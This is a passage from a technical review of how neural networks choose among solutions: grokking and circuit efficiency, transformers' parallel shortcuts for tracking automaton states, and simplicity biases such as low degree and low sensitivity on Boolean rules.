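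Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account because several rival accounts give no reason to expect it. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) lists several studies that argue for a minimum training set size. One possible reason for this minimum is that too few examples don't determine the rule. But a network that has already learned the rule still fits the smaller dataset perfectly, so a shortage of information wouldn't make it switch back to memorising. The switch would make sense if memorising were a more efficient way to fit the remaining examples, as the efficiency account holds.

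Semi-grokking is a late rise to middling test accuracy. It could happen near the critical dataset size if neither circuit dominates. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs ended this way, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

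Barez and colleagues count both ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions of the theory, but semi-grokking was a much weaker test. In the theory, multiplying a circuit's output by w multiplies its norm by w^(1/κ), where κ stands in for the number of layers. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit ends up with all the strength. If κ is below 2, each circuit has a share proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is its norm at unit strength. With κ = 1.2, as in the simulation, a circuit with twice its rival's P has one eighth of its rival's strength. The theory allows both outcomes, so the absence of semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

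The critical size also depended on the network's starting weights. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that level with only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

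An earlier result appears to conflict with the prediction about weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the modulus to 53, which left about 840 training sums, their networks never generalised at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. They suggest that so few sums are easy to memorise, so the networks need stronger weight decay to learn the rule. On the efficiency account, stronger weight decay cannot change which circuit is more efficient. The runs at the usual weight decay may have been too short for the networks to generalise.

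### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay, so it doesn't account for the million-step run of 2022, which used none. They acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent alone has a similar but weaker effect.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, put the delay down to how a network learns its features, the quantities that its internal units compute. In lazy training the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting weights w₀:

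f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed, random features, and training only changes how the network combines them. That can be enough to fit the training examples, but random features are a poor basis for modular addition. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. On this view, grokking happens when a network first fits its training data lazily and learns good features later.

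A two-layer network trained on 90% of the sums modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, grokked while its weight norm was rising. Grokking therefore does not require a falling weight norm.

They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change and the delay grows. A small constant eliminated the delay, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and in image networks whose starting weights were the same size as before.

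Lazy training alone doesn't produce grokking. The initial features must also suit the task badly, and the dataset must be large enough for a network that learns features to generalise but too small for one that doesn't. In one task, where the target is a quadratic function of d inputs, a network needs on the order of d² examples with fixed features but only on the order of d with learned ones. The delay in generalisation appears at dataset sizes between these two.

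The lazy-to-rich account is largely compatible with circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues assume, without explaining why, that the generalising circuit forms slowly, and slow feature learning is a plausible reason. But the lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why a network with good features would go back to memorising, as happens in ungrokking.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, combine a lazy start with weight decay and prove that the change between them is sharp. Their theorem covers networks in which scaling all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Training starts from weights multiplied by a large factor α, with small weight decay λ. In the lazy phase the weights keep roughly their original direction and shrink in proportion to αe^(−λt). The phase ends when this quantity is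 no longer large, which happens at about

t = (ln α)/λ.

If α is 100 and λ is 0.001, that is about 4,600 units of training time. Doubling α adds about 700 units, but halving λ doubles the time. After this point, training moves towards a solution with a large margin for its weight norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues call an efficient solution. Without weight decay, their modular-addition network still generalised, but gradually.

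Their proof also shows that the late solution is not always the one that generalises. In a simple linear classifier, the early phase favours solutions that spread weight over many inputs, and the late phase favours solutions that use few. When only three of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the network grokked. When the label depended on a random direction through all the inputs, test accuracy started at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, even though the training data stayed the same. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. In modular addition, favouring efficient solutions can lead to generalisation because the network happens to be able to represent the true rule efficiently.

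### Separating weight norm from the choice of circuit

An older account explains grokking mainly by the weight norm itself. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued that large weights allow a network to fit its training data, but that test loss is low only within a middle range of norms. In their account, a network that starts with large weights fits the data at once and generalises when weight decay has brought its norm into that range. Varma and colleagues reverse cause and effect, as *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out. They argue that the network first finds an efficient circuit, and its norm can then fall without harming accuracy.

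Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by fixing the norm. When they left a two-layer network alone, it grokked at almost the same norm every time, with a variation of 1–2% across different amounts of training data. When they instead rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value, the networks still grokked at whatever norm they held, so the usual value was not a threshold they had to reach. The time to grok grew exponentially with the norm from 15% below the usual value to 15% above it, roughly doubling with each extra 10%. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect because training soon restored the norm.

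So no particular norm is required, which counts against the original version of the norm account. The result is consistent with the efficiency account, because at a fixed norm the circuit that produces larger logits still gives the lower loss. But Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits, so they have not shown that this is the reason. The pattern also changed in networks with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales internal activity, and it held only partly on a parity task.

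Other recent work supports treating weight decay as one of several pressures. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small networks on addition modulo 10 and found that 20% of runs grokked with no weight decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking under two other penalties, one of them the ℓ1 penalty that had failed for Nanda and colleagues. If efficiency decides the outcome in such cases, the relevant quantity is presumably whatever is penalised, which may not be the ordinary weight norm.

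Theorists have also begun to combine the lazy-to-rich account with the one based on weight norm. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards smaller weights among solutions that all fit the training data. In the model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay can occur without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test performance.

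### Predicting the winner and predicting the delay

Under weight decay, circuit efficiency can be used to predict which circuit the network should end up with, at least for datasets well above or well below the critical size. It doesn't predict when this will happen. Nanda and colleagues could track the generalising circuit as it grew, but they could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

More recent work gives formulas for the delay that depend mostly on the training settings. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, and finds that scaling in modular addition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the same relation from the lazy-to-rich account and recovers it across an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. We therefore can't use the delay to determine which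 account is right, since more than one leads to the same formula.

The formula isn't universal either. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) fitted the delay across 384 configurations of networks trained on modular arithmetic. Doubling the weight decay shortened the delay by about 36%, whereas the formula predicts 50%. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster, and a weight decay above roughly 1 prevented grokking. The fit explained 73% of the variation. The fit also can't hold near the smallest workable datasets, where the delay rises much faster than a power law as data are removed.

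Greater efficiency can make a generalising circuit more likely to win out but also delay the transition to it. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after the transition. A more efficient generalising circuit has a smaller final norm, so by this law the delay is longer.

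## Automata: step-by-step simulation against shallow shortcuts

A network can memorise part of an addition table, but not the outcome of every possible sequence of a hundred symbols. On long sequences, training mostly selects among different ways of carrying out the same rule. One works through the symbols in order, and others process many at once.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time. A transition function δ gives each new state from the previous state and the current symbol:

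qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The state holds everything about the past that can affect the future. Parity needs two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. In permutation composition, the state is the current order of a few objects, and each symbol rearranges them. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120. Mathematicians call these sets of rearrangements S₃ and S₅. State tracking means reporting the state as the symbols arrive.

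### Eight symbols in eight steps or in three

Take three objects in the order ABC and two symbols. S swaps the first two objects, and R moves the first object to the end. For the input S R R S R S R R, the step-by-step method gives:

| Symbol | start | S | R | R | S | R | S | R | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | ABC | BAC | ACB | CBA | BCA | CAB | ACB | CBA | BAC |

A recurrent network updates an internal state as it reads each symbol, so it can follow this procedure directly, in T steps for T symbols. A transformer processes all positions at once, and its only sequential steps are its layers, so it would need about one layer per symbol to follow the same procedure.

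The parallel method combines neighbouring symbols before computing the state they will act on. We can write each rearrangement as the order it produces from 123, so S is 213 and R is 231.

- Round 1: SR = 132, RS = 321, RS = 321, RR = 312
- Round 2: 132 then 321 = 231, and 321 then 312 = 132
- Round 3: 231 then 132 = 213

In round 2, for example, 321 reverses any order, so it turns 132 into 231. The final result, 213, turns ABC into BAC, as before. Each round doubles the number of symbols a result covers, so T symbols take about log₂ T rounds, or seven for a hundred symbols. This works because composition is associative, which means the grouping doesn't matter as long as the symbols stay in order.

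### How shallow a shortcut can be

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length T. Such a shortcut can be perfectly correct. The paper proves that a transformer can use the pairwise method to simulate any automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T and MLP blocks whose width grows as the square of the number of states.

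Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. For parity, one layer can be enough. Attention spread evenly over the string gives the number of ones, and the MLP block computes whether that number is odd.

S₃ requires two such counts, one after the other, however long the sequence is. A swap reverses the direction of later rotations, so each R counts as +1 after an even number of Ss and −1 after an odd number. In the example, the five Rs contribute −1, −1, +1, −1 and −1. The total is −3, which is 0 modulo 3, so there is no net rotation. The three Ss amount to one swap, and the answer is again BAC.

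The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, from the 1960s, extends this idea by splitting an automaton into simple parts, much as a whole number splits into primes. For solvable automata, the parts are modular counters and memory units that hold a value until a symbol resets it. Liu and colleagues showed that one transformer layer can simulate either kind, so the depth depends on the number of states but not on T.

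The hard automata contain a group of rearrangements that doesn't split into counters. The smallest such group is A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can't simulate these automata on long inputs unless two classes of parallel circuit, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

### What training found

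To see whether training finds any of these shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, with the correct state supplied at every position. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy when the transformer had enough layers.

| Automaton | States | Does a constant-depth shortcut exist? | Fewest layers to reach 99% |
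|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along nine squares | 9 | Yes | 2 |
| Symmetries of a square | 8 | Yes | 3 |
| Even permutations of four objects (A₄) | 12 | Yes | 10 |
| All permutations of four objects (S₄) | 24 | Yes | 13 |
| Even permutations of five objects (A₅) | 60 | Probably not | 7 |
| All permutations of five objects (S₅) | 120 | Probably not | 13 |

Whether a constant-depth shortcut exists doesn't predict the depth that training needed. A₅ took fewer layers than its subgroup A₄, even though A₄ has a constant-depth shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may be easier for larger groups because their labels carry more information. Training was also unreliable. With 12 layers, the best parity run reached 100% accuracy, but the median run reached 86.4%.

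The evidence that these networks use shortcuts is mainly behavioural. Sixteen layers can't carry out a hundred steps one at a time, so the networks must be doing something more parallel, but accuracy alone doesn't show which method they use. Attention maps gave more detail for the walk along nine squares, where the walker stays put if it tries to move past either end. Some attention heads spread their attention evenly, as counting moves requires. Others attended to the walker's most recent visits to an end square, which make all earlier moves irrelevant. Both patterns match a two-layer shortcut that Liu and colleagues had constructed by hand, but they didn't intervene on the heads to confirm that the networks use them this way.

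### Where the shortcuts fail, and what a scratchpad repairs

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones at test time, and the errors were concentrated on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training. A network that counts the ones and then converts the total to odd or even would fail in this way, because its training included few strings with unusual totals. This explanation is inferred from the errors, since nobody located the count inside the network.

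Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped but didn't fully fix this. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, kept perfect accuracy in all these tests. So a partly learned computational shortcut can also be a shortcut in the everyday sense, a rule that works in training but not in general.

A scratchpad has the network write down intermediate states, as in chain-of-thought. Liu and colleagues alternated input symbols with states, so that each prediction needed only the latest state and the next symbol. The scratchpad alone did not improve results on longer strings, because the network could ignore the written states and use the same parallel computation as before. When they also added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions, the transformer learned the step-by-step solution and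 handled longer strings and different proportions of ones. This solution is slower than the parallel computation because the network has to generate T states in sequence.

### The associative and parity-associative algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, identified two parallel algorithms that transformers use for permutations. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations from S₃ or S₅.

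The associative algorithm is the pairwise method. The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the total rearrangement is odd or even, then separately computes the remaining information needed to identify the state. In the eight-symbol example, three swaps make the result odd, so the state must be BAC, ACB or CBA. A second computation, similar to the pairwise method, identifies it as BAC. Li and colleagues found that the second computation differed between runs and seemed brittle, possibly relying on memorised cases.

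Patching distinguishes the two algorithms. Suppose the first of the eight symbols changes from S to R, which changes the answer. Researchers run the network on the altered input, but after a given layer they restore the original internal activity at the first few positions. In an associative network, the first symbol's effect has spread to a block of two positions after one layer, four after two and eight after three. The number of positions that must be restored to recover the original answer therefore doubles with each layer. In a parity-associative network, the parity reaches the final position in the early layers. Restoring the first four positions after the second layer can then recover the rest of the answer but leave the parity wrong.

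The second test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Probes could read the parity from fairly early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only from the last layer of the associative networks, or not at all. The two tests always agreed on which type a network was. Parity-associative networks also had early attention heads that focused on odd permutations.

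Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation across the layers, and this mechanistic evidence counts against it. But they caution that other algorithms could produce the same evidence.

Both types of network were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative networks did. In the parity-associative networks, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full state did.

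### What steers the choice between them

Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a network learned. Architecture and initialisation had a more systematic effect, while model size had little. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues don't explain why the families differ.

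Training on an intermediate task first could control which algorithm a network learned. Networks first trained to predict parity alone went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia networks, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Randomly initialised networks always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, each built around a few "topics" that made some symbols more common. Training first on purely random symbols had no effect, so the structure of the documents mattered.

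A network's errors early in training predicted which algorithm it would learn. Networks that ended up with the parity-associative algorithm learned the parity of the whole sequence first and the exact state later. Those that ended up with the associative algorithm improved on both together and tended to reach a lower loss sooner. Training can therefore settle on the parity-associative algorithm even though it fits the data less well in the end, apparently because parity gives it an early advantage. To compare architectures and starting points, Li and colleagues classified networks by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 steps, so those proportions come from a behavioural proxy for the full patching tests.

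### Getting stuck on a partial answer

Parity is one example of a broader kind of partial answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that small transformers often narrow the state down to a class and then guess within it. For S₃, parity defines the class, which leaves three possible orders, and accuracy settled at one third. For A₄, a network chose the right class of four states 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time.

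A network can work out these classes without knowing the order of the symbols. Zhang and Li proved that the best possible accuracy for a predictor that ignores order approaches one divided by the class size as sequences get longer. When they shuffled the earlier symbols, the transformers' predictions barely changed beyond the short opening stretch that the networks tracked exactly. Training for longer helped little. After five million updates, an S₄ network could track the exact state for only nine symbols. However, most of these networks had three or four layers, while S₄ needed 13 in the 2022 experiments.

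Recurrent networks also learned partial solutions, but of a kind that Zhang and Li did not find in standard transformers. On A₅, each network that succeeded first tracked the positions of two of the five objects. This left three possible even arrangements of the other three objects, so accuracy paused near one third before rising. A step-by-step method can track two objects without the others because it has their current positions when each symbol arrives. A method that combines blocks of symbols in advance must represent each block's effect on every position, since the two objects could be anywhere when the block starts.

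The evidence for the recurrent networks is mechanistic. When Zhang and Li copied a few components of the internal state from one sequence into another, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 symbols followed the copied positions. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related process in which recurrent networks trained on parity start with separate internal states for different histories, then merge those that have the same consequences, and suddenly generalise to strings of any length. Transformers similarly merged their attention patterns but not their internal states.

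### Learning with written steps, and taking them away

Several later studies support the idea that written steps lead transformers towards a step-by-step solution. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of transformers that wrote out every state. Patching showed that the late MLP blocks largely determined the next state. In the last block, they could assign 90% of the units to particular states. Each of these units was active for the combinations of previous state and current symbol that lead to its state, so the network had in effect learned the automaton's transition table. It also handled new mixtures of symbols that an LSTM could not.

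A transformer that writes out its steps may still learn a solution that fails on longer problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track states with chain-of-thought. The learned solution works well on longer problems for cyclic groups, as in modular addition, but poorly for groups of permutations.

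Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much a network reuses across lengths. Their sharing factor is

κ = (total examples needed by separate networks, one per length) / (examples needed by one network for all lengths).

A κ above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For addition modulo 5 with chain-of-thought, the transformer's κ was 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed over three times as much data as separate networks for each length combined. Recurrent networks had a κ well above 1 when they received the correct state alongside each symbol.

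This result is behavioural and doesn't necessarily contradict the transition table that Zhang, Du and colleagues found. In both studies, the written states came after the whole input, so the network had to find the right symbol for each step. It could use the same transition table at every length but still need a different way to find the symbol.

Without intermediate states, the gap was wider. An LSTM learned parity for lengths up to 30 from 54 examples when it saw only the final answers. The transformer failed at lengths up to 20 with any amount of data that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried. (Parity's high sensitivity to single bits, which came up earlier, is one likely reason.)

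A network can also learn a task with written steps and then do it without them. Deng and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, gradually removing the steps from the training text, and used it to teach transformers multiplication. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a modular counter, first training transformers to write every state. Direct training on the final answer failed, but after gradual removal, even some one-layer transformers could give the final state of a long sequence immediately, which they could not have done by simulating the steps layer by layer.

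As the written states were removed, accuracy often stayed high on ordinary test sequences but fell on sequences with unusual totals. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude from behaviour alone that removing the states can turn a step-by-step solution into a shortcut. Counters with a prime modulus were the hardest to convert. The researchers suspect this is because the Chinese Remainder Theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with modular addition, cannot split a prime modulus.

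### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times, which makes it partly recurrent. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth. The input listed the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network had to output the node a given number of hops from a starting point. At one learning rate, a four-layer block applied eight times solved the task in all five runs, while a 32-layer transformer solved it in none. At a lower learning rate, the 32-layer transformer solved it in four of five runs.

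In the looped network, probes could read successive nodes of the path at successive depths, and patching confirmed that the network used them. In the ordinary network, on a four-hop question, probes could not read any node after the start in the first 25 layers. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30. Sharing weights therefore seems to favour gradual progress along the path, although the looped network did not simply take one hop per pass.

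Looping doesn't lead to a single algorithm either. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied two looped designs on chains of relations between entities. One kept the current entity at the answer position and updated it on each pass, while the other moved intermediate results from position to position along the input. Swapping internal states between examples changed later answers as each description predicted, including on chains longer than those in training. Both designs eventually failed on much longer chains because small errors accumulated. On some tasks the networks also extrapolated correctly without representing every intermediate state, so success on longer inputs doesn't prove step-by-step computation.

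Looping doesn't guarantee success on the hard groups either. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), ordinary and looped transformers got every state right on at most 14.4% of S₅ sequences of length 40, a length within the training range. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that looping over layers extends the depth limit without removing it, because the state still moves to a deeper layer with each symbol. Feeding information back may help more. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that a transformer with feedback solved S₅ sequences of up to 12 symbols and half of those with 16. A standard transformer of the same size, trained for eight times as long, did no better than chance on sequences longer than eight symbols.

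### When the shortcut becomes available

Which algorithm a model learns can also depend on how early in a sequence a shortcut becomes usable. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) tests this on sequences in which each term depends on a fixed number of earlier terms. A shortcut here is an easier formula that gives the same answers but uses terms from further back. For example, suppose each term is the sum of the previous two, modulo 2. Starting from 1, 1, the sequence repeats 1, 1, 0, so copying the term three places back also works. The original rule can predict the third term, but the copying rule can first be used at the fourth.

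For rules that depend on three earlier terms, the delay determined what the transformers learned. With a short delay, they learned the shortcut and had difficulty learning the original rule. With an intermediate delay, they learned the shortcut first and the rule later. With a long delay, they tended to learn the rule directly. The evidence is the accuracy at each position, since a network that has learned only the shortcut fails on the early terms.

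## Boolean rules: which completion of unseen inputs is learned

A Boolean rule maps a fixed number of bits to one of two values, so we can list all its inputs and outputs in a table. If researchers leave some rows out of training, several rules fit the remaining rows, and the network's answers on the omitted rows show which rule it learned.

Suppose three voters each vote +1 or −1, and the target is the majority vote. In training, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1, so the network sees six of the eight possible inputs. Written as a polynomial, the majority is

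M = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

On every visible input at least one of x₁ and x₂ is +1. That makes (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) zero, so x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this into M gives a second rule that fits the visible inputs equally well:

G = (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

The two rules differ on both hidden inputs:

| Hidden votes | M | G |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −3 |

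The networks in these experiments output real numbers, so an output of −3 is possible. The sign of G matches voter 3's vote when the other two both vote −1.

To predict which rule a network will learn, researchers have tried using each rule's degree, its sensitivity and the length of the shortest program that computes it.

### Lowest degree

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term, so M has degree 3 and G has degree 2. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023), the source of the voting example, found that several kinds of network tend to learn the lowest-degree rule that fits the training data. The paper breaks ties by adding up the squared coefficients at each degree and comparing the totals from the highest degree down. An earlier paper, *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*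 (2022), proposed a similar bias for cases where one bit never varies in training.

The main proof covers a random features model, a network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights while the output weights are trained. Gradient descent that starts with the output weights at zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data. Random features contain very little of any high-degree term, so a term of degree k requires a squared weight norm of at least the order of dᵏ, where d is the number of input bits. With 15 bits, that is on the order of 225 for degree 2 and 3,375 for degree 3.

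The proof assumes that the rule depends on a few bits while the total number of bits grows, and that the activation function is suitable. With squaring units, for example, terms of degree 1 have no advantage over terms of degree 2, and with ReLU the bias is weaker. Abbe and colleagues also proved versions for simple linear networks, but their evidence for transformers is experimental.

They trained encoder transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on all the visible inputs of 15-bit rules. One target was the product x₀x₁, and the hidden case was the one where both bits are −1. This is the XOR problem from the start of the report in different notation. The transformer learned almost exactly x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 on the hidden case instead of +1. Another target treated all 15 positions alike, but the transformer learned a lower-degree fit without that symmetry.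 MLPs with four hidden layers learned a mixture that kept part of the high-degree term.

The bias toward lower-degree rules can weaken when the input has few or no irrelevant bits. When the transformer was trained with one bit of a four-bit parity fixed, it almost recovered the full parity rule if those four bits were the whole input. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the lower-degree rule instead.

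Causal attention, which lets each position see only itself and earlier ones, can also weaken the preference for low-degree rules. In one test, the target was the product of the first two of 16 bits, and one of those two was always +1 in training. A causal transformer without position embeddings gave the product a coefficient of 0.55 when the first bit was fixed, but −0.02 when the second was. Degree can't explain the difference, because the competing rules have the same degrees in both cases.

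In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) changed which rule a transformer learned by changing its architecture. On two-bit parity, their ordinary transformer got every visible input right and every hidden one wrong in all five runs. They then added a mask, a learnable term in the attention scores that initially favoured the interactions needed for the correct rule, and the transformer got every hidden input right. When they instead built the same pattern into the starting weights, training erased it and accuracy on the hidden inputs stayed at 0%. On three-bit majority, the mask raised accuracy on hidden inputs from an average of 60% to 100%. The method is not a general remedy, because designing the mask required knowing which interactions mattered.

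### Lowest sensitivity

Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. For the majority vote of three bits, no single flip changes the output when all three bits agree, which happens for two of the eight inputs. For each of the other six, flipping either of the two bits in the majority changes the output, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5.

| Rule on three bits | Degree | Average sensitivity | Inputs where no single flip matters |
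|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all three | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Majority | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of all three | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| AND of the first two | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two measures are related. Hahn and Rofin use the identity

average sensitivity = Σ (degree × total squared coefficient at that degree).

For the majority, this is 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5, and for G it is 2.5. On the networks' raw outputs, then, sensitivity favours the majority and degree favours G. If we keep only the sign of G's output, its sensitivity falls to 1.25, and both measures favour G.

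Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs. They began with untrained networks, because if training resembled drawing random weights until a network fitted the data, it would usually learn the rules most common among random networks. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed much less sensitive rules than LSTMs. With the starting weights used in practice, both computed rules with low sensitivity, and the transformers' rules were somewhat less sensitive.

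They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, so there was no correct rule to find. Both fitted the labels perfectly, but the transformers consistently learned less sensitive rules. In another test, the label was the parity of four of the 40 bits. With 30,000 examples, transformers learned that rule, while LSTMs fitted every training example but stayed near chance on new ones. With only 1,000 examples, transformers overfitted too.

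Bhattamishra and colleagues don't regard low sensitivity as a direct explanation for the parity result. They also found that transformers didn't show the same tendency on two sentiment classification datasets.

Hahn and Rofin attribute the preference to the fragility of sensitive rules mentioned earlier. This fragility puts sensitive rules at sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply around the solution. If gradient descent tends to find flatter minima, it should fill in missing rows with less sensitive rules.

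To test this, the researchers trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit rules, then recorded their answers on all 1,024. The resulting rules were less sensitive than the originals, especially with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on the complete tables also reached flatter minima for the networks' rules than for the original ones. But a random ten-bit rule has a sensitivity of about 5, so another rule that fits the training data can easily be less sensitive. The experiment supports a bias toward less sensitive rules, but it doesn't show that training finds the least sensitive rule that fits.

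Low-degree rules can have flat solutions too. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) constructs transformer weights for rules with ω terms of degree D and proves that the sharpness of these solutions grows no faster than ωD³. Flatness could therefore explain both biases, but the result doesn't show that training favours the rule with the lowest degree.

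Average sensitivity doesn't show how many inputs have an output that no single bit flip would change. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) counts these inputs and proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many of them once the strings are long enough. Parity and "report the first bit" have none at any length, whereas majority has exponentially many. By this count, majority should be easier to learn than the first-bit rule on very long inputs, even though its average sensitivity is higher. In the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned both rules at moderate lengths, so the theorem doesn't yet distinguish them in practice.

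### Shortest program

Degree and sensitivity disagree more clearly on the two AND rules in the table. If the third bit is always 1 in training, "all three bits are 1" and "the first two bits are 1" both fit. Degree favours the rule that ignores the third bit, while sensitivity favours the one that uses it.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tested this with 20-bit inputs in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* Half the training inputs were all ones, and the rest had a single zero among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test inputs, the zero was among those last five. A minimum-degree rule ignores bits that never vary in training, so it would miss the zero, but a decoder-only transformer got every test input right.

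Sensitivity predicts this outcome, since the AND of all 20 bits is 24 times less sensitive than the AND of the first 15. Zhou and colleagues instead explain it by program length. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and kept only operations they expected transformers to learn easily. The resulting language, RASP-L, has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as comparing two of them or moving to the next one. As a simple model of training, they propose that a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. The AND of all 20 bits takes one line, which searches the whole input for a zero, and ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer.

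Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every bit is relevant to the target. Zhou and colleagues also used causal attention, which sometimes weakened the minimum-degree bias in Abbe and colleagues' tests. The experiment still shows that the preference for low degree isn't universal, but it can't distinguish the effect of program length from that of sensitivity.

### What longer inputs can reveal

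Rules that accept inputs of any length can also be compared by program length. Two programs may agree on every training length and differ on longer inputs, so accuracy on longer inputs is evidence about which one the network learned. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to succeed on longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data.

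They trained decoder-only transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four had simple RASP-L programs: counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeats. Networks trained on these four tasks also did well on longer inputs. Those trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect up to 150. The researchers could not write simple programs for addition, parity or copying with repeated symbols, and networks trained on these tasks did poorly on longer inputs. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

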